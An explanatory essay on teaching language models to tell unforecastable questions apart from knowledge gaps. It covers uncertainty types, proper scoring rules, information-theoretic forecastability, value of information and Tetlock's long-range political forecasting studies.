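# Teaching Language Models to Recognize Unforecastable Questions

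## What makes a question unforecastable?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of text, and people put questions about the future to them as readily as questions about the past. Some questions defeat a model because it lacks a fact that exists, or that somebody could work out from available information. This is a knowledge gap. Other questions defeat everyone. A question about the future is unforecastable when no available information improves on its base rate, which is how often outcomes of that kind have happened in a comparable set of past cases. The wording of a question seldom reveals which sort it is. Consider four, all asked in early December 2026:

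1. On what date did Francis Reichelderfer leave office as chief of the US Weather Bureau?
2. On what date did Rachel Reeves leave office as Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer?
3. On what date will António Guterres leave office as secretary-general of the United Nations?
4. On what date will John Healey leave office as Chancellor of the Exchequer?

Reichelderfer ran the Weather Bureau in the mid-twentieth century, and the date he left is in the public record. A model may or may not have learned it in training. Reeves left the government on 20 July 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). A model whose training text ends before that day cannot have learned this and may answer as if Reeves were still in office, but a web search would supply the missing fact in seconds.

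Guterres's departure is in the future, but anyone can forecast it with some confidence because his term ends on 31 December. A little doubt remains because the Security Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) also mentions a term extension among the contingency plans. Healey was still Chancellor when HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) came out on 28 October, and no search will find the date he will stop being Chancellor.

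Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with all the knowledge available. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin: no extra context or training data would improve on a 50% prediction of heads. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to a model's prediction of the next word. The prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain about it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and even an ideal model would divide probability among them.

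By this classification, the Reichelderfer and Reeves questions involve only epistemic uncertainty, and the Guterres question involves very little of either kind. The Healey question looks mostly aleatoric, though some information surely bears on it, such as the timing of the next general election. It is harder to classify if the prime minister has already decided on a reshuffle, because then someone knows the date but no outside forecaster can find it out. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) handles such cases by calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller foresees reducing it by gathering information, so the label depends on the modelling context. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the different ways researchers use the two words. Researchers also dispute whether chance is anything more than ignorance. The definition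 of an unforecastable question avoids that dispute by referring only to *available* information.

### Scoring a probability

A perfect system for answering factual questions would always give the right answer with full confidence. In forecasting, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out, people want the uncertainty itself as the output. A probability forecast states it as a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the ideal model as one that predicts the aleatoric uncertainty, which for the coin means answering 50%.

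The simplest probability forecast is the base rate. *AlphaBet* (2026), a work on training language-model agents to forecast, gives a formula for calculating it from historical counts. If k events happened in n years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is 1 − exp(−kt/n). For example, if ministers of a certain rank have left office 11 times in 30 years of combined service, a given minister has a 3% chance of leaving in the next month and a 31% chance of leaving within a year. The formula assumes that departures happen at a steady rate, which may not be true in practice.

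Forecasters call a set of probabilities calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who always predicts the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes one month from another. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore also consider sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, and note that base-rate forecasts often lack it.

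A scoring rule measures both qualities at once. The best known comes from Reichelderfer's own bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed averaging the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. In the version now usual for yes/no questions, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so the original scores are twice those given here.) In Brier's example, a forecaster gives ten probabilities of rain, it rains on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scores 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, the best possible for a constant forecast, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

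The log score is the other common choice. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 if the forecaster gave that event a 50% probability, 3.51 if they gave it 3%, and infinite if they gave it 0%.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so that forecast gives the lowest (best) expected score. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. For an event with a 3% probability, the expected difference is lowest when the forecaster says 0%, so scoring this way rewards rounding a small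 risk down to zero.

The same algebra shows that the term p(1 − p) remains however honest or skilled the forecaster is. For a fair coin, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a minister has a 3% chance of resigning in any given month, and no obtainable information distinguishes one month from another, the best expected score is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, more than eight times better than the coin's. Yet neither event can be forecast beyond its base rate. The minister's score is lower because resignations are rare, so a 3% forecast is close to the outcome in most months. Over a year, the probability of resignation rises to 31% and the best expected score to 0.21, although nobody knows anything more or less about the minister.

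So a good Brier score does not show that a question was forecastable. Gneiting and Raftery give a related warning about comparing scores across different sets of questions, where the intrinsic predictability of the events gets mixed up with the performance of the forecaster. Meteorologists' usual remedy is a skill score, which sets the base-rate forecast at 0 and a perfect forecast at 1. On that scale the best forecasters of the coin and of the minister both get exactly 0. (The remedy has a cost: Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the score underneath is.)

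### Forecastability as a quantity

What the skill score hints at, information theory can state exactly. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, defines the forecastability of an outcome Y as

F = H(Y) − H(Y | information available now).

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. It can be read as the average log score that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities should still expect. A certain outcome has entropy 0, the fair coin has 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the 3% resignation has 0.135. The first term, H(Y), is the entropy for someone who knows only the base rate. The second is the average entropy that remains once the forecaster has used all the information now available. Forecastability is the difference between the two, which is how much that information reduces entropy on average.

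Suppose, for example, that a minister is under formal investigation in one month out of ten, and that the chance of resignation is 21% in those months and 1% in the others. The overall rate is still 3%. But a forecaster who knows about investigations faces an average entropy of 0.102 nats instead of 0.135, so the forecastability is 0.033 nats, about a quarter of the original uncertainty. The expected Brier score falls only from 0.029 to 0.026, so someone comparing raw scores could easily miss that one forecaster has important information the other lacks.

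Forecastability depends on the horizon, the time between a forecast and its resolution. Catt works through a simple process in which each value is a fraction φ of the last one plus random noise. With φ at 0.3, forecastability is 0.047 nats one step ahead and under 0.005 at two. With φ at 0.95, Catt's formula gives about 1.16 nats at one step, 0.22 at ten and 0.02 at thirty. (Catt writes that the ten-step and thirty-step values are above 0.5 and 0.1, which is inconsistent with the formula.) Forecastability can also rise again at longer horizons. In a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, a forecaster who sees only the current value has 0.14 nats at one month, almost nothing at six, and around half a nat at twelve. Forecasts that fail at one horizon may therefore succeed at a longer one. Fixed election dates might well produce similar rises in the forecastability of officials' tenure.

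Forecastability depends just as much on what counts as the available information. Catt insists that an outcome is forecastable or unforecastable only relative to a declared set of information. The dates in the Reeves and Healey questions are both very uncertain given only the memory of a model trained in early 2026. Adding everything a search engine can reach in December 2026 removes the uncertainty about Reeves but hardly changes the uncertainty about Healey. The size of the knowledge gap is this drop in uncertainty. A claim that a question is unforecastable has to refer to the wider set of information, since otherwise a model could make any question unforecastable by not searching.

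### What follows when forecastability is near zero

Catt's central result is that forecastability equals the largest improvement in expected log score that any method can achieve over the base rate. The expected log score of any forecasting method is H(Y | information) plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the method's, which is never negative. Someone who always forecasts the base rate has an expected score of H(Y), so the largest possible improvement is H(Y) − H(Y | information). Catt credits this identity to DelSole's earlier work on the predictability of climate.

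A companion paper, Catt's *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), explains that at horizons where forecastability is at or below some small threshold ε, no method can beat the base rate by more than ε, however complex it is. Catt calls this "complexity futility". A bigger or better-trained model can shrink only the penalty term, and changing the rest requires new information. A forecaster can still be right to give a probability at such horizons, such as 3% a month.

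The equality holds only for the log score, but when forecastability is near zero it constrains other measures too. For yes/no questions, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that the possible gain in Brier score is at most half the forecastability in nats. Fano's inequality gives a similar limit for questions with many possible answers. For example, if a minister is equally likely to leave in any of the next sixty months and no information helps, it implies that anyone who names a single month will be wrong at least 83% of the time. The true figure is 98%; the inequality is loose, and for yes/no questions it gives no useful bound. Catt's broader statement, that no method can gain materially under *any* loss when forecastability is near zero, requires a cap on the loss from a single error, because when the event is a catastrophe, moving its probability by one percentage point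 may matter a great deal.

Three other limits matter more for political questions. The first is that forecastability is an average over situations. If a resignation letter leaks in advance once in ten thousand months, the leak adds less than 0.0005 nats to forecastability, but in the month it happens the answer is almost certain. A type of question can therefore have near-zero forecastability even when a particular instance can be forecast on a particular day. A model that flags questions as unforecastable based only on their type would wrongly flag the resignation question in the month of the leak.

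The threshold ε is also a choice. Catt treats it as a decision about how much improvement justifies the effort and does not prescribe a value. A fixed value can be badly misleading for rare events, because the forecastability of a 3% event can never exceed its entropy of 0.135 nats. The investigations in the invented example provide only 0.033 nats. A threshold of 0.05 would exclude them, although they separate a 1% risk from a 21% one.

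Someone also has to estimate the quantity from data. This seems to work tolerably for time series. Catt reports that, across more than 42,000 series, those with more measured information about their own future had lower forecast errors, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.72 at five of six sampling frequencies. But Catt recommends the method for single series with at least 200 observations, far more than a war with no close precedent offers, and cautions that a regime change in the series can make earlier estimates unrepresentative.

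### Three senses of "no knowable answer"

People who say that nobody can know the answer to a question may mean only that the outcome is not yet settled. This is true of almost everything in the future, so it is useless as a reason for declining to forecast. A model that relied on it would refuse to forecast when Guterres will leave office, even though it could name 31 December.

They may instead mean that no available information improves on a known base rate. This is exactly true of the coin, and may be roughly true of the month of a minister's resignation, at least when no scandal is under way. The forecaster can still usefully report the 3% and add that more research is unlikely to improve it. This is what "unforecastable" mainly means here.

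Or they may mean that there is no defensible base rate. Suppose the question is which side a given country would take in a war between two powers that have never fought each other. One analyst might count every war since 1945 in which the country had to choose, while another might count only those in which an ally came under attack. If the first count gives 5% and the second 60%, and there is no reason to prefer either, the formula for forecastability cannot be applied, because H(Y) needs a base rate. *AlphaBet* tells forecasting agents to skip the computation if they would have to invent the inputs, since "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". The difference from the minister example is one of degree. Analysts can also disagree about whether to count all ministers or only chancellors, but if the two rates are 2% and 4% a month, the choice matters little.

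All three senses assume that the question has, or will have, a definite answer, which a vague question lacks. "Will Healey last long?" has no answer, even in hindsight, until someone specifies how long counts as long. "Leave office" also needs defining, since a chancellor may move to another department without leaving the government. Better wording fixes this vagueness without any knowledge of the future.

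Questions with a false premise need a correction, and they can be harder to spot. Suppose a user asks in December 2026 on what date Rachel Reeves will leave office as Chancellor, more than four months after she left in the July reshuffle. A model with no knowledge of the reshuffle might reply that nobody can know, and give the rate at which chancellors usually leave. That would be a sensible answer to the Healey question, but here the model should say that Reeves has already left.

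## Is the line between ignorance and chance worth drawing?

A model that answers "nobody can know this" is distinguishing its own ignorance from chance. Researchers disagree about whether this distinction is real or useful. Some hold that chance is just another name for ignorance. Others think the distinction is too blurred to help with language models. Still others accept that it shifts with the information, time and money available, but find it useful anyway. A practical objection is that if a calibrated probability already contains everything a user needs, there is little reason to teach a model to add an unforecastability flag, an explicit statement that nobody could now do much better than the base rate.

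### Chance as a name for ignorance

A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but coins obey the laws of mechanics. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance, which would change the uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic. The same is true of dice, turbulent air and most other textbook examples. Quantum mechanics may be an exception, though some interpretations of it are deterministic.

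On this view, probabilities describe what people know, not the world. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti, among others, and raises a difficulty. Someone can be uncertain about the chance itself, for example about how biased a coin is, so a chance seems to be something other than a degree of belief. De Finetti's answer was that anyone who thinks the order of an endless series of tosses is irrelevant must bet as if the coin had some unknown bias, so people can keep talking about bias without believing in chance.

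A more practical objection is that calling uncertainty "irreducible" excuses people from looking further. The supposed limit of what anyone can know tends to be the limit of the forecaster's own model. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, which leaves large errors however much data someone collects. By one common definition those errors are aleatoric, and a person who accepts the label may never try a curve.

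The physics does little to help a user who asks in December whether a minister will resign in January, because nobody can measure the state of every particle involved. But the warning about excuses applies fully to language models. When a model labels a question unforecastable, the label is trustworthy only if there is evidence that somebody has looked for a way to forecast it.

### Definitions that conflict

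Kirchhof and colleagues object for a different reason. They list seven schools of thought on what the two words mean, and some of them contradict one another even in trivial cases. For example, a forecaster might be sure that the prime minister has already decided whether to dismiss a certain minister, but have no idea which way. The probability of dismissal is then either 0 or 1, and the forecaster finds each equally plausible. Some of the schools disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty the forecaster has.

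Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the models that still fit the evidence, which here is at its maximum of 0.69 nats. Others define it by how many such models remain, and would call it close to zero because there are only two. If the forecaster instead found every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible, the disagreement measure would fall to 0.19 nats while the counting measure would reach its maximum. A third group measures how far the case lies from the training examples, so their answer would depend on how many similar ministers the forecaster had studied.

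Researchers also disagree about how to define aleatoric uncertainty. Some define it as the error that remains for the best model of a chosen type, which includes the errors of the straight line. Others exclude those errors and count only the variation in outcomes among cases with identical inputs. Many methods calculate epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, so any dispute about one carries over to the other. Kirchhof and colleagues also report that, in practice, estimates of the two are often almost perfectly correlated.

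The line is even less clear in conversation. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper about engineering risk, also makes the label depend on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. By that standard, a chatbot's uncertainty is epistemic while it might still search or ask the user something. Any uncertainty left when it stops becomes aleatory, but would become epistemic again if the chatbot found another query to try.

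The question is still disputed. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, conclude that splitting uncertainty into ignorance and chance gives no stable signals, especially when a model meets unfamiliar inputs. They propose a third kind, domain uncertainty, about whether an input belongs to the range of cases the model has learned from. Domain uncertainty seems relevant to wars. If two powers have never fought each other, several models might agree on which side a third country would take simply because they all extrapolate in the same way. Aldomà and colleagues observe that disagreement among models measures uncertainty only about the hypotheses those models contain.

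Kirchhof and colleagues suggest three replacements for the old pair:

- *Underspecification uncertainty* arises when the user has left something out. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for instance, depends on the country.
- *Interactive learning* means asking follow-up questions to fill such gaps.
- *Output uncertainties* are explanations in words of which answers are still possible, why the model cannot choose between them, and what could reduce the uncertainty.

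The first two would help with a question such as "Will Healey last long?", which is vague. They would not help with the question of what date Healey will leave office, because it is already clear and the user has no missing fact to supply. The third would help, but it brings back the old distinction, because a model that has to explain what could reduce its uncertainty must sometimes answer that nothing available could. Kirchhof and colleagues still accept that the old terms are useful for choosing training data, and ask researchers to define them each time.

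### Reducible with what?

Much of the confusion clears up once we specify how new data would be acquired. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on this. The proof uses a hidden coin that has landed heads or tails. A model trains on examples from one region, where every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden one, and then predicts labels in another region, where the label always matches the hidden coin. The model can do no better than 50% in the second region. A billion more examples from the first region would not help, but a single example from the second would reveal how the hidden coin landed.

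This uncertainty fits neither of the usual categories. It is not aleatoric, since someone who had seen the hidden coin would be certain, yet no amount of ordinary training data removes it. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only a different source would reduce, and notes that a single "epistemic" figure doesn't distinguish the need for more data from the need for different data. Political forecasters face both situations. Another thousand articles about a minister's speeches may not help predict a reshuffle when one page of the prime minister's diary would give the date.

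*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion using decision theory. Given a decision and a way of measuring losses, it defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best available action. For squared error on a yes/no question, this is p(1 − p). The reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall with new data, and it has a definite value only once someone specifies the loss, the learning method and the policy for gathering data.

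*The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives the usual rule that a source is worth obtaining only if its expected value exceeds its cost. The horizon also matters, as it does for forecastability.

The line between ignorance and chance therefore depends on what information is available, how hard it is to get more, and how far ahead the question looks. It can still be useful, just as it helps to know before setting out that a place is too far to walk, even though that depends on the walker and the time available.

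### Is a calibrated probability enough?

There is a serious argument that the flag adds nothing. In 2011 American officials gave President Obama estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, which ranged from about 30% to 95%. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) reply in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range is logically no different from a single number for choosing among actions. Suppose one urn contains 40% red marbles and another 80%, and someone who cannot tell them apart must draw from one. Their chance of drawing red is 60%, and they should bet as they would on a single urn with 60% red marbles. By the same reasoning, a person who must act now on a 50% forecast need not care where the 50% came from.

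But people can often find out more before they act. A model might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a parliamentary vote having passed, when the result of the vote is already published but the model hasn't looked it up. If half of all such votes pass, the model is perfectly calibrated on both kinds of question, and its expected Brier score on each is 0.25. Looking up the result would reduce its score on the vote to 0, while no research before the toss would improve its expected score on the coin.

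The general rule is short to derive. Let p be the forecast now and P′ the forecast after some piece of research. Nobody knows P′ in advance, but for a forecaster who updates correctly its average must be p, since otherwise they should have moved already. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) before the research and the average of P′(1 − P′) after it. The average of P′² is p² + Var(P′), so the expected score after the research is

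p(1 − p) − Var(P′).

The expected gain from research is thus Var(P′), which measures how much the forecast is likely to move. It can be anything from 0 to p(1 − p), so p sets only the upper limit. An unforecastability flag means that the actual value is close to 0 for every available kind of research. Some cases fall between the coin and the published vote, such as a bill for which a count of supporters would move the forecast to 20% or 80%.

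| Question | Forecast now | Forecast after research | Expected Brier score now | Expected Brier score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bill with a count of supporters | 50% | 20% or 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Vote with a published result | 50% | 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the log score, the gain is the expected fall in entropy. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding intermediate questions whose answers would inform a larger one, uses the same measure of value. Learning the count of supporters lowers entropy by an expected 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. *CruxBench* cautions that nobody can observe this value for a single question, because only one answer to the intermediate question comes true and nobody sees how the forecast would have moved under the other. A flag on one question is therefore hard to prove right or wrong.

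The gain in score can also save a user money, though the amount depends on the decision. Suppose an event would cost a user £1,000 and protection against it costs £400. At 50%, the user should buy protection. If they could learn the outcome first, they would buy it only half the time and save £200 on average. The count of supporters would save £100 on average. If protection cost only £100, the user would buy it whether the count moved the forecast to 20% or to 80%, so the count would save nothing. But information that never moves the forecast cannot improve any decision, so an accurate flag is useful even to a model that knows nothing about the user's plans.

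Calibration tests cannot supply the missing information. In Young's example, a model that answers 50% passes every calibration check, even though one observation from elsewhere would settle the question.

The flag would be redundant if users knew that the model always searched until nothing more was worth finding. Such a model would already have looked up the vote, as a defender of bare probabilities could point out, and any 50% it reported would reflect irreducible uncertainty. But models stop searching for many reasons, including limits on time and cost, and users can't tell from the 50% alone why the model stopped.

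A better objection is that a yes/no flag is crude. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) recommends giving a precise estimate and saying how far it would probably move. For example, a forecaster might give 37% and add that an hour's thought would likely move it up or down by a factor of two. The flag only marks cases where the expected movement is near zero. When a model can estimate how far its forecast would move, reporting that would be more informative than the flag.

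People seem able to use this kind of information. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence in a forecast into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the forecast's responsiveness to new information. In a survey experiment with national security professionals, each of the three separately affected how participants judged high-stakes decisions. In another, untrained people recruited online could tell the three apart when making political forecasts. Because these were surveys, they show that people understand the distinction but not that it improves their decisions.

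Their division also shows a limit of the flag, which covers responsiveness but not reliability. The 50% estimate for a fair coin is reliable and will not change, while a guess about which side a country would take in an unprecedented war may be just as fixed but rest on almost no evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a case in which reliability mattered in its own right. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian site was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the rest of the programme and so reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to strike, on the grounds that a pre-emptive attack needed evidence of an imminent threat.

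### False flags and missing flags

A false flag discourages research that would have helped. In the example with £400 protection, a user who believes nobody can know the result of the published vote gives up £200. The mistake also tends to go unnoticed, because people who have stopped looking do not come across the answer.

A missing flag does less harm per question but may be more common. The user might spend an evening trying to improve a forecast that can't be improved. Or they might assume the bare number came from analysis when it is only a base rate or a guess. Kirchhof and colleagues cite testimonies from users who trusted a model's answers blindly when its stated certainty was high enough.

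The more research costs, the less accurate flags need to be. Suppose a user stops searching whenever they see a flag, and a fraction f of the flagged questions could have been settled, at a value of £200 each. Trusting a flag then loses £200 × f on average and saves the cost of the search. If the search would take an evening that the user values at £20, trusting flags is worthwhile only when fewer than one in ten is false. For a web search costing 50p, the limit is one in 400. So a model should run the cheap searches itself before it flags anything, and flags are most useful for sparing people expensive research.

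### What to tell the user

Suppose a user asks whether a certain minister will leave office within a month. The base rate is 3%, and a search has found no sign of trouble. A model could refuse to answer, give the probability alone, or give the base rate and add that little could improve on it.

When the model refuses to answer, the user doesn't get the 3% estimate. If they fall back on 50%, their expected Brier score is 0.25 instead of 0.029. They also can't tell whether the model refused because it lacks a fact, because a rule bars political predictions, or because nobody knows the answer.

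"3%" alone is enough for someone who has to decide immediately. It may also be the best output for another program, because, as Kirchhof and colleagues concede, software can apply a threshold to a number more easily than it can interpret an explanation. But a human reader cannot tell from the number alone whether to keep looking for information.

The fuller reply might be: "About 3%, which is how often ministers of this rank leave in a given month. I found no reports of an investigation or a planned reshuffle. Without one, more research is unlikely to change the figure much." This takes a few seconds to read and gives the reasons for the flag, so a user who has heard about an investigation knows to disregard the flag. The reply should also mention any date on which news is due. If a vote takes place tomorrow, for example, a user who can postpone the decision needs to know that waiting a day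 will reveal the result, which research today cannot do.

This form of reply needs adjusting when there is no defensible base rate. In the question about a country's side in a war, one set of past cases gives 5% and another gives 60%. By the reasoning about urns, someone who finds the two equally plausible and must act today should use the midpoint, 32.5%. But a user who sees only that figure cannot know that a different choice of cases would have given 5% or 60%. The model should report both rates, say which cases each is based on, and add that no available evidence favours either.

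## How far ahead can political events be forecast?

To flag a political question as unforecastable, a model needs an estimate of how far ahead anyone can forecast questions like it. Most of the evidence comes from human forecasters, much of it from experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. This evidence can establish only a lower limit on how far ahead forecasting is possible. If people beat the base rate at some distance, the events were forecastable at that distance, but where people fail, a better forecaster, human or AI, might still succeed.

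### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which led to a 2005 book, collected forecasts from some 280 anonymous volunteers. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and according to Cato Unbound, all of them did some forecasting in their work.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a grant-maker's review of the evidence, describes the design of Tetlock's study. Each expert considered four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it, and gave probabilities for about seventeen outcomes, most of them divided into three possible futures. One question was whether the largest party in a stable democracy's legislature would lose that position, keep it or strengthen it, either at the next election or over the next two. Another was whether economic growth would speed up, slow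 down or stay about the same. The options covered every possibility without overlapping, so Tetlock could calculate how well a "dart-throwing chimp" would do by picking at random.

The main questions looked one, three or five years ahead. Many people concluded from the results that experts did no better than the chimp, and that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead. Tetlock encouraged the second idea when he and Dan Gardner wrote in 2015 that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

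Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, correct both readings. The experts did beat random guessing. They struggled to beat people forecasting outside their own field, and on leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators they also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, at a rate that varied by region, period and type of outcome. But the project could not show whether forecasting beyond five years is futile, because very few of its longer forecasts had come due.

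Accuracy declined only slightly within five years. Open Philanthropy compares forecasts for one to two years ahead with longer ones, mostly for three to five years. On Tetlock's scale, the experts' shorter forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes and their longer ones about 13%. For non-experts, the figures were 14% and 13%. Most of the difficulty was already present in the first two years, which suggests that it came more from the kind of question than from how far ahead the events were.

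### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked for some much longer-range forecasts, and by 2022 the periods of 25 years or less had all ended. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates were countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, plus "any terrorist group". The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, and the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years.

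The samples were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of whom described themselves as proliferation specialists. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, eleven specialized in proliferation and nine in borders or secession, with some overlap. They chose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and spent about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues relied mainly on the Brier score and checked the results with the log score. They compared the forecasters with someone who always predicts no change, and with someone who always gives the base rate for the period. The second comparison is demanding, because it uses the frequencies that actually occurred, and nobody in 1997 knew how many borders would move by 2022. These are the average Brier scores:

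| Questions | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
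| Borders and secession | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All scores get worse at longer horizons, including those of the base-rate forecast. This is partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and the term p(1 − p) grows as their probability rises towards 50%. A skill score, which puts the base-rate forecast at 0 and a perfect forecast at 1, removes most of this effect. Based on the rounded figures in the table, the proliferation experts' skill was about 0.67 at ten years and 0.5 at 25, while the non-experts' was about 0.33 and 0.2. At five years only one proliferation event had happened, and the scores are too small to compare after rounding. On borders, both groups had a skill of about a third at five and ten years, but only about an eighth at 25.

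Border forecasts therefore lost their value faster than proliferation forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that their Brier score worsened 2.5 times as fast per year. Base rates cannot explain the difference, since the base-rate forecast worsened by 0.08 in both cases.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to three commentators, the same team measured how well forecasters separated events from non-events. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. As the forecast horizon lengthened from five to 25 years, the AUC on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

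Experts had no advantage on questions about borders, but both groups beat the base rate when Tetlock and colleagues pooled the three periods. A question can therefore be forecastable even if expertise doesn't help, perhaps because the useful information is in the newspapers.

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast similarly argues that well-informed outsiders can understand a border dispute but tend to miss technical obstacles to building a bomb. The 25-year forecasts fit this fairly well. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and Taiwan 7%, while experts gave them 6% and 1%. The experts gave Pakistan a higher chance than the generalists did, 71% against 51%, so they were not simply more cautious. They did slightly worse on Iran, giving it 52% against the generalists' 46%.

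Poast is also encouraged that forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly. But someone who always answered "no" would have been right 92% of the time on proliferation and 85% on borders.

### How much can 47 forecasters show?

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The long-range questions were an afterthought, the measures of expertise were crude, and the forecasters were in a hurry. The probability scale had no options between 0 and 10%, so forecasters had to round small risks up or down, and 65% of all answers were zero.

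The statistical tests overstate the number of independent events. The tests on proliferation treat 126 combinations of candidate, year and horizon as separate cases. Only ten of these count as events, five for Pakistan and five for India and North Korea combined. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, one after the other. A forecaster who understood that one rivalry would have done well on seven of the ten.

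Forecasts can also be scored only against the one history that happened. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. The experts scored better because nobody used one. If somebody had, the experts would have had the worse average log score, 3.21 against 2.63. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the true risk was substantial or negligible.

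The researchers also tested alternative histories. Counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly increased the experts' advantage. Assuming that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded made the border scores a little worse but left experts and non-experts level. These checks help answer the objection that one lucky outcome decided the comparison, although the researchers chose which alternatives were plausible.

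### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a contest between two schools of thought. Radical Skeptics hold that tiny, unmeasurable causes can change the course of history, so apparent long-range skill is luck. One of their arguments is path dependence. In *Why prediction is pointless*, Collins gives an example from Tetlock's book: a technology can win a decisive lead over its competitors without being the best in the long run. If early accidents settle the outcome, studying the competitors' merits won't help much in predicting it.

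Moderate Meliorists reply that many systems correct themselves after a disturbance. They expect pockets of predictability that last until some shock, and think even the shocks are sometimes partly foreseeable.

The results would favor the Skeptics if experts never beat non-experts at long range and both groups did worse than base-rate extrapolation. They would favor the Meliorists if experts beat both non-experts and base-rate extrapolation on every topic. The results were mixed, and each school can explain away the ones it dislikes. Skeptics can attribute experts' success on proliferation to luck on easy questions, and Meliorists can say that the science of borders is still immature.

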